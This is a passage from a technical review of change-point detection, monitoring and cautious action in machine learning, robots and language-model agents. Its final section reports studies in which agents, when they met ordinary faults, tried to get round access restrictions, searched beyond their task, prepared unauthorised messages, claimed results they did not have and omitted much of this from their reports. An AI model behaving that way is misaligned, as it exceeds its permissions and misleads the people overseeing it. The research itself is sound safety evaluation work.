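This guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. A gambler who keeps betting in a quiet period tends to lose, since a multiplier of 1.4 followed by one of 0.6 leaves 84 percent of the original wealth. After a change, the gambler has to win back those losses. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, reduce the problem by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times, so that the one who starts just after the change has no losses to win back. In their experiments, when a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales. But they prove that, under this guarantee, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period.

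*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that if a monitor keeps adding new cases to its reference sample, cases from after the change gradually make later ones look normal. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing every new case with a fixed sample.

### Adapting to mild shifts

An ordinary test martingale raises an alarm about any lasting change it can detect, including one the model handles well. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, there is no need to retrain the model. Retraining might be necessary if the patients became much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe were especially dangerous to children.

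WATCH distinguishes these cases with two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main martingale, which monitors the model's errors, begins to reweight the reference cases so that they resemble the new inputs. In the earlier example of a lender whose share of applicants under 30 rose from 20 to 35 percent, each old case under 30 would count 1.75 times. The main martingale's wealth stays low unless the model's errors are stranger than those of the reweighted cases, in which case it grows until it raises an alarm.

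The pair of martingales also gives a rough diagnosis. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests concept drift. If both react, the diagnosis is a covariate shift too extreme for WATCH to adapt to. WATCH's diagnosis could be wrong, however, when covariate shift and concept drift occur together.

In one experiment, a model predicted values in an American survey of medical spending, giving each prediction as a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. After 500 cases, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs in a way that made the predictions slightly more reliable. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH also narrowed the ranges, which still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time.

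In a second experiment, they brightened photographs to different degrees. When they slightly brightened fewer than half of the images, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When they brightened 60 percent of the images more strongly, WATCH's wealth rose, but WATCH raised an alarm only at the highest level of brightening, with 70 percent of the images affected.

A third experiment measured the delay in detecting concept drift on three data sets. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1 percent, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect the drift, while an earlier method that tracks how often the predicted ranges fail took 537, 603 and 803. When the methods only had to average 20,000 observations between false alarms, the difference was much smaller, and on one data set the earlier method was as fast as WATCH. Ordinary martingales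 were as fast as WATCH throughout, so reweighting prevents unnecessary alarms but does not speed up the detection of concept drift.

Like any other error-based detector, WATCH has to wait for the correct answers before it can calculate the model's errors. Its guarantee also requires accurate weights, which it has to estimate from the new inputs, so an alarm may mean only that the estimate was poor.

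### When the guarantee does not apply

The guarantee for ordinary martingales assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Many real series violate this assumption even when nothing important has changed, because neighbouring observations resemble each other.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested the assumption on real series such as weather, traffic and electricity use. A Kalman filter corrected the output of a fixed forecasting model, and a martingale monitored the errors of the corrected forecasts. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm, although the guarantee would have allowed only about seven. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the real series may have contained genuine changes. But the full system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. When independent artificial scores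 replaced the filter's errors, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm.

In this system the filter kept learning, and each alarm changed how it learned, so the monitor affected the data it monitored. An AI agent would create a similar loop if an alarm changed its actions and those actions changed what it observed next.

The response to the alarms then made the forecasts worse. Each alarm made the filter adapt faster and partly reset its estimate of its own uncertainty. During a brief disturbance in the weather series, repeated alarms kept this response active. With one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times that of the same filter without the monitor. With the other two, the filter's errors grew out of control in all six runs. Limiting the influence of extreme errors on the filter was simpler, worked much better against isolated spikes, and did not need the guarantee. Han and Qu conclude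 that such systems lack a response that does limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

### Changes that do not affect the decision

A correct alarm may be useless if the change is harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports this problem in a label-free monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor stayed silent in only half of the cases where the inputs had changed harmlessly. Requiring a drop in the model's confidence as well raised this to 83 percent, while the detection of harmful changes fell only from 80 to 77 percent. The added requirement did not help on bank-marketing records, where the model's confidence fell sharply even though the change was harmless.

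*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes another approach and calls a change harmful if it raises the model's average loss too far above its normal level. Yet a higher loss does not always mean that a different choice would be better. Suppose a shop uses a courier that takes 2 days on average, while a rival courier takes 3. If snow adds 2 days to both, deliveries get slower, but the shop still has the faster courier. If the rival instead cuts its time to 1 day, the shop should switch, even though its own deliveries are no slower than before.

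Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore measure the regret of the present decision:

regret = expected cost of the present decision − expected cost of the best available decision

Both costs refer to current conditions. The shop's regret is 0 days in the snow and 1 day after the rival improves. The method, called RADAR, raises an alarm when regret is significantly above a tolerance the operators choose.

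RADAR first infers how the decision-maker weighs different goals, such as cost against reliability, by finding the weights under which the present decision was the best one in the original data. It then uses half of the recent data to find the best decision under those weights, and compares it with the present decision on the other half. The comparison needs separate data because a decision chosen to fit one sample will look better on that sample than it really is.

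Zheng and colleagues demonstrated RADAR on a simulated series with two changes. The variance changed after 1,000 observations, but the current decision remained the best. The mean changed after 2,000, and a different decision became better. A standard change-point detector signalled after both changes and stopped once each had passed out of its window of recent data. RADAR did not signal after the first change, and after the second it kept signalling for as long as the decision remained inadequate.

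A change in variance is harmless only if the cost depends on the mean alone. If the shop had to refund every parcel that took more than 4 days, less predictable deliveries could make the rival the better choice even if neither average had changed.

RADAR behaves like the monkeys' locus coeruleus neurons, which fire in bursts at rare targets that call for an action but not at rare distractors.

In a larger test, Zheng and colleagues used pictures of clothing, footwear and accessories to represent demand for shelf space. When they changed the kinds of clothing but kept each group's share of demand the same, two tests for changes in the images raised alarms in all 50 trials at the highest level tested. RADAR did so in 6 percent. They then changed the shares so that a different allocation became better but the cost of the current one hardly changed. RADAR detected this in 68 percent of trials,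 while monitoring the current allocation's cost detected it in only 4 percent. A general test for changes in the images detected it about as often as RADAR, at 66 percent, so RADAR's advantage was in ignoring harmless changes.

They also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police department's patrol zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. A standard change-point statistic was above its alarm threshold at every check. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, before the workload imbalance between zones reportedly rose by 18 percent in 2017. The zones the department adopted in 2019 reduced the imbalance by 43 percent, so a better plan existed by then. But nobody can verify that the old plan became inadequate in June 2016, and the date depends on the tolerance the researchers chose.

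### What RADAR must know in advance

To calculate regret, the operators must specify the available decisions and how the cost of each depends on the observations. RADAR can infer the weights of the goals but not the form of the cost function. It also needs an initial period without changes, in which the current decision was the best. Besides the tolerance, the operators must fix the number of checks, because RADAR uses a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms over the whole period.

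Sometimes several sets of weights explain the original decision equally well. If the present decision is adequate under some but not others, more recent data cannot settle whether it is adequate, and the operators have to find out more about what the decision-maker wants. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that the decision is adequate, since, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, it may also result from uncertain weights or too little data.

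A wrong cost function is harder to notice, because RADAR would keep calculating regret from it. If a courier changed status code 7 from "delivered" to "returned", the calculated regret of an agent's decisions could stay at zero while customers waited for parcels that were going back to the shop.

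## From an alarm to cautious action

Before engineers can connect an alarm to an agent's decisions, they have to choose a signal for the detector to monitor. Choosing one is harder for an agent than for a credit-scoring model because the agent's own actions affect the data it receives.

### Monitoring predictions instead of inputs

Suppose the shop's agent starts handling foreign orders as well as domestic ones. Its lookups now return customs codes and longer delivery times. A detector that compares new inputs with old ones would raise an alarm, even though the courier has changed nothing.

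Monitoring how well the agent predicts the next observation from its current situation and latest action is more informative. If the agent already knows how foreign lookups behave, its prediction error stays low when it switches to them and rises only if the courier's interface changes. The feedback is also immediate. However, the error also rises in situations the agent has never encountered. The agent should be cautious in both cases, but only a real change in the environment is a reason to discard old knowledge.

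Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, built a detector of this kind for a simulated walking robot that learns a model of how its own body moves. The model's error shifts while the robot is still learning, so a fixed threshold would cause false alarms. The detector therefore measures how many standard deviations, z, each error lies above the recent average, and feeds the result into a CUSUM:

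new score = max(0, old score + z − 0.5)

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 8. Five errors in a row at 2.5 standard deviations above average would trigger it, since each adds 2 to the score. But the moving average would also hide the gradual wear of a motor.

Rewards are a poorer signal. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the raw total reward of each episode, it missed the change in four of six runs and detected it thousands of episodes late in the other two. Smoothing the totals first cut the average delay to between 50 and 105 episodes, but caused about 300 false alarms before the change. Their own method, which looks for sudden movements in the smoothed totals, took about 250 episodes to detect the change and raised about ten false alarms. A fall in reward also appears only after the agent has started doing worse.

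An agent cannot detect some changes until it acts differently. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) consider a robot whose current task hardly uses one of its joints. If that joint's motor weakens, the robot's observations can stay exactly the same, so no passive detector could find the fault, and the robot has to move the joint on purpose. Their method chooses the test movement that should reduce expected loss the most for the effort it takes. *DARLING* (2026) instead runs tests at regular intervals, for example every 20 rounds if the test frequency is 0.05.

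The shop's agent could do the same by looking up a few parcels that staff know were returned. This check would reveal that status code 7 has changed meaning, which a count of failed calls misses.

### When to pause

Suppose the agent can either carry on as planned or pause. Let p be the probability that the regime has changed, L the loss from acting on a stale model if it has, and C the cost of pausing. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × L, because the agent loses nothing extra if the regime is the same. Pausing costs C in either case. The agent should therefore pause if:

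p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

The table applies this rule to the probabilities for the reliable courier from the worked example of Bayesian online change-point detection. A pause carries a loss of 20, in staff time and delay.

| Failures in a row | Probability of a change | Expected loss if L = 100 | Expected loss if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12 (carry on) | 120 (pause) |
| 2 | 62% | 62 (pause) | 620 (pause) |
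| 3 | 94% | 94 (pause) | 940 (pause) |

When 100 is at stake, the threshold C / L is 20 percent and the agent pauses at the second failure. When 1,000 is at stake, the threshold is 2 percent and the agent pauses at the first. Because the threshold varies by action, the agent needs the probability itself and not only an alarm with a fixed threshold.

Before any new failure, the hazard rate of 0.01 gives a probability of change of about 1 percent. An action that could lose 1,000 has an expected loss of 10, so the agent goes ahead. If the possible loss were more than 2,000, the rule would always require a pause, even with no sign of a change. That is sensible for very harmful actions, which people also tend to check routinely.

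The rule depends on a probability that may be wrong. If the hazard rate were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the probability after the first failure would be only 1 percent, and the agent would carry on with 1,000 at stake.

The estimate of the loss can also be wrong, because it may come from the same model that is in doubt. For example, an agent that had only seen the clean-up tool empty folders, before the tool began to delete them, would put the loss from using it close to zero. The agent would then not pause, however likely it thought a change was. Engineers could avoid this by setting L according to the worst an action could do, and in particular whether anyone could undo it.

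Expected loss also ignores how bad the worst case is. A 1 percent chance of losing 100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 1,000, but a shop that could not survive the larger loss should pause sooner. Finally, the rule assumes that a pause avoids the whole loss. If the agent only waits, it will face the same decision with the same probability later, so it has to use the pause to gather information.

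### Checks, reversible steps and handing over

The least disruptive response is often a harmless test. After one failed call, the agent can repeat the lookup before it cancels anything. If the lookup succeeds, the probability of a change falls to about 5 percent. With 1,000 at stake, that is still above the 2 percent threshold, so the agent would need more than one success before cancelling.

Reversible steps reduce the possible loss, but not the agent's uncertainty. The agent could mark four hundred orders for cancellation and wait until the next day to cancel them, or cancel one and see what happens.

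In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build this kind of caution into planning. A separate detector signals to their agent that its environment has changed, but not how. The agent then values each action by the worst situation the action could lead to, whereas an ordinary planner would use the average. Suppose one action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 50, while another always gains 1. The first has the higher average, 4, but the pessimistic agent chooses the second because its worst outcome is better.

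A shield can block an action after the agent has chosen it. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates the new dynamics as the agent acts. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from the sizes of past errors, to adjust the region it treats as safe. Such a shield is probably least reliable just after a change, when it has few errors from the new dynamics.

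Asking makes sense when someone else already knows the answer. For example, the courier's staff would know whether they had retired an interface. If nobody can answer in time, the agent can hand control to a person or a simpler system.

Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G*, propose a sequence of responses for the programs that control mobile networks. After a drift alarm, the system first recalibrates the affected program, then retrains it on recent data, then replaces it with another. It falls back on a rule-based safety policy only if no substitute exists. People make the final decision on high-impact steps such as replacing a program. The design still needs a deployment study to determine which drift test and threshold to use.

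This sequence puts repair first and caution last, which may suit a network where a bad setting slows some connections. Where a mistake could do lasting harm, the system should switch to the safety policy first, and can make repairs while that policy runs.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems cannot stop. Luo and colleagues give the example of an emergency service whose dispatch plan is out of date because traffic has changed, but which still has to send ambulances while it works out a new plan. A drone that switches off its motors in mid-air will crash. Even a software agent can do damage by stopping if it leaves a shop's customer records split between an old database and a new one.

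In these cases "pause" has to mean a specific fallback with risks of its own, and the agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss = p × (loss if the regime has changed) + (1 − p) × (loss if it has not)

Suppose a drone calculates a 62 percent probability that a change has occurred. Flying on leads to a loss of 100 if there has been a change and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 62. Switching off the motors leads to a loss of 500 in either case. Hovering leads to a loss of 30 after a change and 20 otherwise, which gives an expected loss of about 26, so the drone should hover.

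The fallback must also work in the new regime. A drone whose fallback is to hover will rise after dropping a heavy load if it keeps its old thrust. Engineers therefore need to test a fallback under the changes that might trigger it, as well as in normal conditions.

It also helps to separate the parts of a system that can stop from those that must keep running. In Ghassemi and colleagues' design, a large AI model sets goals over seconds or minutes, while small local programs control the radio equipment many times a second. If the large model stops, the network runs less efficiently but stays up.

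### When to resume

An agent should resume when it has good evidence that its new model is adequate for the next task, which may be well after the alarm has gone quiet. Nguyen and Huynh use a lower bound on the return, the total reward the agent expects from a task:

lower bound = expected return − standard deviation × √((1 − α) / α)

Here α is the accepted probability that the true return is below the bound. The agent acts if the bound meets a required minimum, and otherwise uses a fallback.

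With α at 10 percent, the bound lies three standard deviations below the expected return. Suppose the agent expects a return of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and the minimum acceptable return is 60. The bound is 50, so the agent uses the fallback. If further tests reduce the standard deviation to 6, the bound rises to 62 and the agent resumes, although the expected return is still 80.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate. In simulated robots with one weakened motor, the method failed in 15 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 21 percent for seven other ways of choosing the test movements. When the motor was weakened to degrees not used in calibration, the method failed in 27 percent of cases, even though the robots used the fallback 64 percent of the time. A version without a safeguard against weak evidence used the fallback only 15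 percent of the time and failed in 29 percent of cases, so the safeguard made the robots much more cautious but only slightly more reliable.

Better detection did not always improve performance. On a simulated four-legged robot, Nguyen and Huynh's method found 56 percent of the faults, but a method that found 6 percent earned a slightly higher return.

An agent can also resume normal planning in stages. Luo and colleagues' agent stops planning for the worst only in situations where it has gathered enough new data and where outcomes are not too random. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), a drone likewise plans less conservatively as its uncertainty about its own movement shrinks. Both agents have to keep acting to some extent, because otherwise they would collect no data from the new regime and never have grounds to resume.

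### Why learning and acting need separate controls

An agent that learns quickly has a wrong model for less time, but it still needs caution because it relies on very few observations. Suppose the courier's interface is failing and the agent tries an alternative address, which it expects to work 10 percent of the time. The first call succeeds. The estimate rises to 19 percent with a learning rate of 0.1, and to 91 percent with a rate of 0.9. If the agent cancels orders whenever it trusts a lookup at more than 90 percent, then at the higher learning rate it would start cancelling them after one lucky call.

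Raising the learning rate after a change improves accuracy, but it can also let the agent take drastic action on less evidence. Engineers can prevent this with a second control that limits risky actions until the agent has made enough observations in the new regime. This control matters more if the agent tends to explore after a surprise, as animals often seem to.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) similarly distinguishes safe policy learning, which limits the total harm an agent does over time, from safe action selection, which limits what it may do at each step. An agent could stay within its total limit and still take one very dangerous action. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* adds that methods of the first kind usually make only the finished policy safe, not the learning that leads to it. These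 methods may therefore fail to keep an agent safe while it relearns after a change.

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone with two such controls. When a change seems likely, the first weakens the drone's old beliefs about its own motion by raising their variance, for example fourfold. The second gives more weight to staying on course, relative to saving effort, as the drone's predictions become more uncertain. Firmer correction is a careful choice for a drone that has to keep flying, but would not be for every machine.

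In real flights, the drone followed a figure of eight with a swinging load and dropped the load partway. With the heaviest load at the highest speed, its average distance from the planned path was 12.0 centimetres, compared with 13.5 without change-point detection and 26.9 with a fixed model. Most of the improvement came from continuous adaptation, and detection reduced the remaining error by 11 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the second control. It also measured only how closely the drone followed the path, which matters for safety, and did not count crashes or near misses.

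### Two robot arms in one workspace

Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested safety more directly in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*. They simulated two robot arms over an area of 60 by 40 centimetres. One arm picked up and placed objects. The other helped, competed for the object, got in the way or did very little, and switched once between these behaviours without warning. A "collision" meant that the arms' hands came within 10 centimetres of each other.

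In episodes of 200 steps, an arm that never adapted had 2.34 collisions after the switch. Arms with a detector that triggered a change of strategy had 1.11 on average, about half as many. Detector quality made little difference. The best detector without inside information found 86 percent of switches within three steps and had 1.01 collisions, while a simple recurrent network found 33 percent and had 1.15. Even an arm that learned of the switch immediately had 1.07.

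Naik and colleagues then ran longer episodes of 300 steps, where the benefit disappeared.

| Arm | Collisions after the switch, 200 steps | Collisions after the switch, 300 steps | Steps with hands under 15 cm apart, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | 2.34 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Naik and colleagues' detector | 1.01 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Mamba, a sequence model | 1.11 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| LIAM, a model of other agents | 0.99 | 3.4 | 13.4 |
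| Told of the switch immediately | 1.07 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

In the longer episodes, the arm without detection did about as well as the best detector and better than two of the others. LIAM found 97 percent of the switches, but the arm using it spent almost three times as long close to the other arm. Naik and colleagues emphasise that their detector kept the arm at a safer distance than telling it about the switch immediately did, and suggest that an abrupt change of strategy briefly brings the arms closer together. But the difference between 4.8 and 5.3 steps is well within the variation between runs. The halving of collisions is evidence that detection can make a robot safer, but the longer test shows that it does not do so reliably.

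The experiment also supports monitoring prediction errors. When the researchers removed that signal from their detector, its score for finding switches fell from 0.56 to 0.12, though they tested this only once. In a cooking game with discrete moves, the detector depended more on its memory of recent events.

### A walking robot that discards old data

Yang measured only recovery. The simulated robot learned to walk, and then either gravity doubled or its motors lost half their strength. The robot trains its model on a store of past experience. One version kept both its model and the full store. A second replaced the part of its model that predicts movement with an untrained one. The third kept its model but cut the store from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000, so data from before the change soon disappeared. The table gives the average reward per episode.

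| Change | Period after the change | Full store | New model | Old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors at half strength | First 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors at half strength | Next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery, and a new model caught up later. Even the best version regained only about half of the roughly 900 the robot had earned before the change, perhaps partly because walking had become harder.

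These comparisons started each response at the known moment of the change. Yang also let the CUSUM detector trigger the response when gravity doubled. In three runs, the detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms. Most of the benefit remained.

When gravity rose by only half, the robot that kept all its data returned to about 900, while the one that discarded its old data reached only about 716, because much of the discarded data was still correct. The size of the response should therefore depend on the size of the change, which a simple alarm does not measure.

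The robot kept trying to walk at full effort, and Yang did not count falls or damage. A real robot that recovered this way might break a leg in the first few thousand frames.

### A language model with a rule-change monitor

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older language model, a puzzle with five objects and a machine that lights up for certain combinations of them. The agent had to work out which objects mattered and whether the machine needed all of those or any one of them. After the machine lit up a set number of times, the rule changed without notice.

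One version of the agent had only the task description. A second also had a guide with four stages, from testing single objects to verifying an answer. The third added monitors that used a smaller model to read the recent conversation and score from 0 to 10 whether, for instance, a rule had stopped working. If that score was 6 or more, the agent received a message that the rule seemed to have changed, along with a new stage for investigating it.

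In the main test, with 50 episodes for each version, the agent with only the guide answered too early, just after the rule had changed, in 28 percent of episodes. Adding the monitors reduced this to 6 percent and raised overall accuracy from 68 to 90 percent. The plain agent answered too early in 14 percent of episodes, so the guide had caused many of the early answers that the monitors prevented. The difference between 14 and 6 percent could be due to chance.

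It is not obvious why the monitors helped. Alderete and colleagues define these early answers as ones the agent gave before it had seen any evidence of the new rule, when a monitor for broken rules should have had nothing to detect. But they identify such answers by how often the machine had lit up, so they would also count answers the agent gave after seeing the old combination fail, which a monitor could have detected. The messages may also have encouraged the agent to keep testing longer.

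Waiting for more evidence before answering is closer to caution than anything the walking robot did. But a wrong answer harmed nobody, so the experiment measured accuracy rather than safety.

The monitors did not help when the rule stayed the same but the right objects lit up the machine only 70 percent of the time. A monitor for unreliable results raised an alarm in 77 percent of these episodes, yet each of the three versions was right in only 73 to 77 percent. Alderete and colleagues attribute this to the stage after the alarm, which gave the agent no procedure for adding up evidence from repeated trials.

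## How language-model agents respond to change during a task

Most language-model agents have no separate change monitor like the one Alderete and colleagues added. They can learn of a change only from what they read while working, such as an error message or a record they open a second time. An agent that has read about a change may still mistake the cause, keep to its old plan, or find a new plan that does harm.

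### Breaking an assumption behind a working plan

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Their software, AGNI, changes one thing that a successful solution relied on, without changing the task. For example, if a solution saved its results in a certain folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only.

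To build such a test, GPT-5.5 solves the original task, lists the assumptions behind its solutions, and proposes changes that would make one of those assumptions false. AGNI keeps a change only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can solve the changed task at least once without being told what is different. AGNI also rejects a change if GPT-5.5 passed the changed task by exploiting the grading.

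Seven models then tried every task five times in its original form and five times in its changed form. The table gives success rates for two of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
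| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

On the third set, TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent. A model's score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of its score on the changed ones. For example, GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but 13 points lower on the changed ones.

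Singh and colleagues deliberately chose changes that broke a plan, so the size of the fall doesn't show how often ordinary software updates would make an agent fail. The changes were also in place from the start of each task. An agent that expected to be able to write to the folder had never done so in that session, so its expectation came from training. The test is therefore more like a case of a wrong prior than a change point. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a design closer to deployment, with streams of 16 to 32 tasks in which the first change comes between the fifth and thirteenth task, after the agent has some experience of the old rules.

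### From recognising a change to revising the plan

To find out where agents failed, Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to assess each run on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. The model marked whether the agent had recognised that something was different, diagnosed what it was, and revised its plan.

| Model | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised the plan | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
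| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes equally often. Assuming the models revised their plans only after recognising a change, GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 96 percent of the runs in which it had recognised the change, and Grok-4.20 in 59 percent. The weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed. GPT-5.5 graded its own runs as well as Grok-4.20's, so the exact gap is uncertain, but its grades agree with the success rates, which came from automatic tests.

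In another version, the instructions stated the change but not how to respond to it. This recovered 71.7 percent of the lost performance on average, ranging from 59 to 82 percent across models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task and rebuild a plan around it. The rest shows that an agent can struggle to act well even when it knows exactly what has changed.

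More reasoning before each action usually helped. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2 to 35.3 percent. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

None of this measures caution, since an agent that stopped at the read-only folder to ask its user what to do would have failed the test. Singh and colleagues cite restoring write access as an example of successful adaptation, but outside a test, someone may have made the folder read-only for a reason.

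### Useful information that agents pass over

An error message is hard to overlook because it stops the agent's plan. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected information that agents could ignore without running into trouble. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, either as a file in its working folder or as a command listed in the help text. For three models, they counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or used it.

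| Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal commands (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

To check whether the agents had suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of two of the models in runs where the agent saw the solution and left it alone. It found no suspicion, and at most 5 percent of these agents said they preferred to solve the task themselves. In the software repairs, more than 96 percent never mentioned the solution. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found the evidence for them correct each time. An agent could still have avoided the solution for a reason it didn't write down.

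The agents were able to use the information. GPT-OSS-120B normally used the solution in 37 percent of runs, but this rose to 53 percent when the researchers interrupted it when it first saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it used the solution from 11 to 37 percent. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

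A ready-made solution differs from a change of regime, and the models date from 2025. But the same habit would do harm after a change that causes no error. For example, an agent might read a notice that the courier's status code 7 had a new meaning and keep using the old one.

### Information that goes out of date

The Llama model that adapted to a shifting series of numbers received every new number in its prompt, but an agent that has looked up a record usually has to look again to learn that the record has changed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the location changed after the agent had read it. In the other, the agent approved insurance claims, and the policy limit changed. The software did not announce either change, but the agent could reopen the original record at any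 time.

The researchers varied what the agent saw just before its final decision:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claims, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claims, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

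In the clinic task, Opus 5 could book correctly once it had the new location, so its difficulty was in finding out about the change. A reminder with a link hardly helped. In the claims task, it rechecked the policy unprompted and made no mistakes. The instructions for that task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have been enough of a hint, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The samples are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement is no longer statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the study.

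Other studies also find that agents gather information early and seldom gather more later. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) had five models search a grid for keys and an exit while conditions changed every 25 steps. Although the models were told that the environment could shift, the four stronger ones did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps. Scanning used energy, so some of this restraint was sensible. GPT-5.2 found its way out of 48 percent of the smallest grids and 26 percent of the largest.

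*LiveGeo* (2026) tested nine models on geographic tasks during which relevant events occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 9 queries per task and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 26, but both made more than 80 percent of them early on. Across all nine models, only about a fifth of eligible runs included a targeted query after an event that mattered to the task. The study also tested discovering a change separately from using it. Success fell somewhat even when agents automatically received every update they needed. It fell further when they had to discover the updates, and again when they had to distinguish the updates from unrelated events.

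*BlindToChange* (2026) tests agents on a recent change with both a direct question about it and a request that depends on it without mentioning it. Frontier agents almost always found the change when asked directly but often missed it otherwise, in many cases because they never checked. Higher reasoning effort helped mainly by getting them to check.

Agents can also easily miss changes in factors they have overlooked. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored an environment and reported which factors affected the outcome, both before and after a change. The two reports were identical in 36 percent of eligible episodes, and in 66 percent for GPT-6-Luna. The reports were usually correct about the factors they included but left others out.

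### Getting round an obstacle

An agent that notices a problem and promptly revises its plan may still act unsafely. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or a web page, and simulated everyday faults like a missing file or a website that temporarily refused further requests. Nobody was attacking the agents or trying to mislead them.

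In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or 64.9 percent, the agent behaved in ways that posed a medium or high risk to security, privacy or safety. Agents searched far beyond what the task required, tried to get round access restrictions, prepared messages to outsiders without permission, or claimed results they did not have. The count includes plans and failed attempts. In their final reports to the user, agents did not mention about half of this behaviour, or 41 percent of the actions that succeeded. By contrast, 406 successful runs without a fault contained one instance of medium-risk behaviour and no high-risk behaviour.

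The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of faults. More than half of the main runs with GPT-5 involved a missing web page. When a local file was missing, GPT-5 agents looked at material outside the task in 53 of 72 runs. At most 6 of 72 runs contained medium- or high-risk behaviour when a piece of software was missing, and at most 4 did when a web page loaded incompletely.

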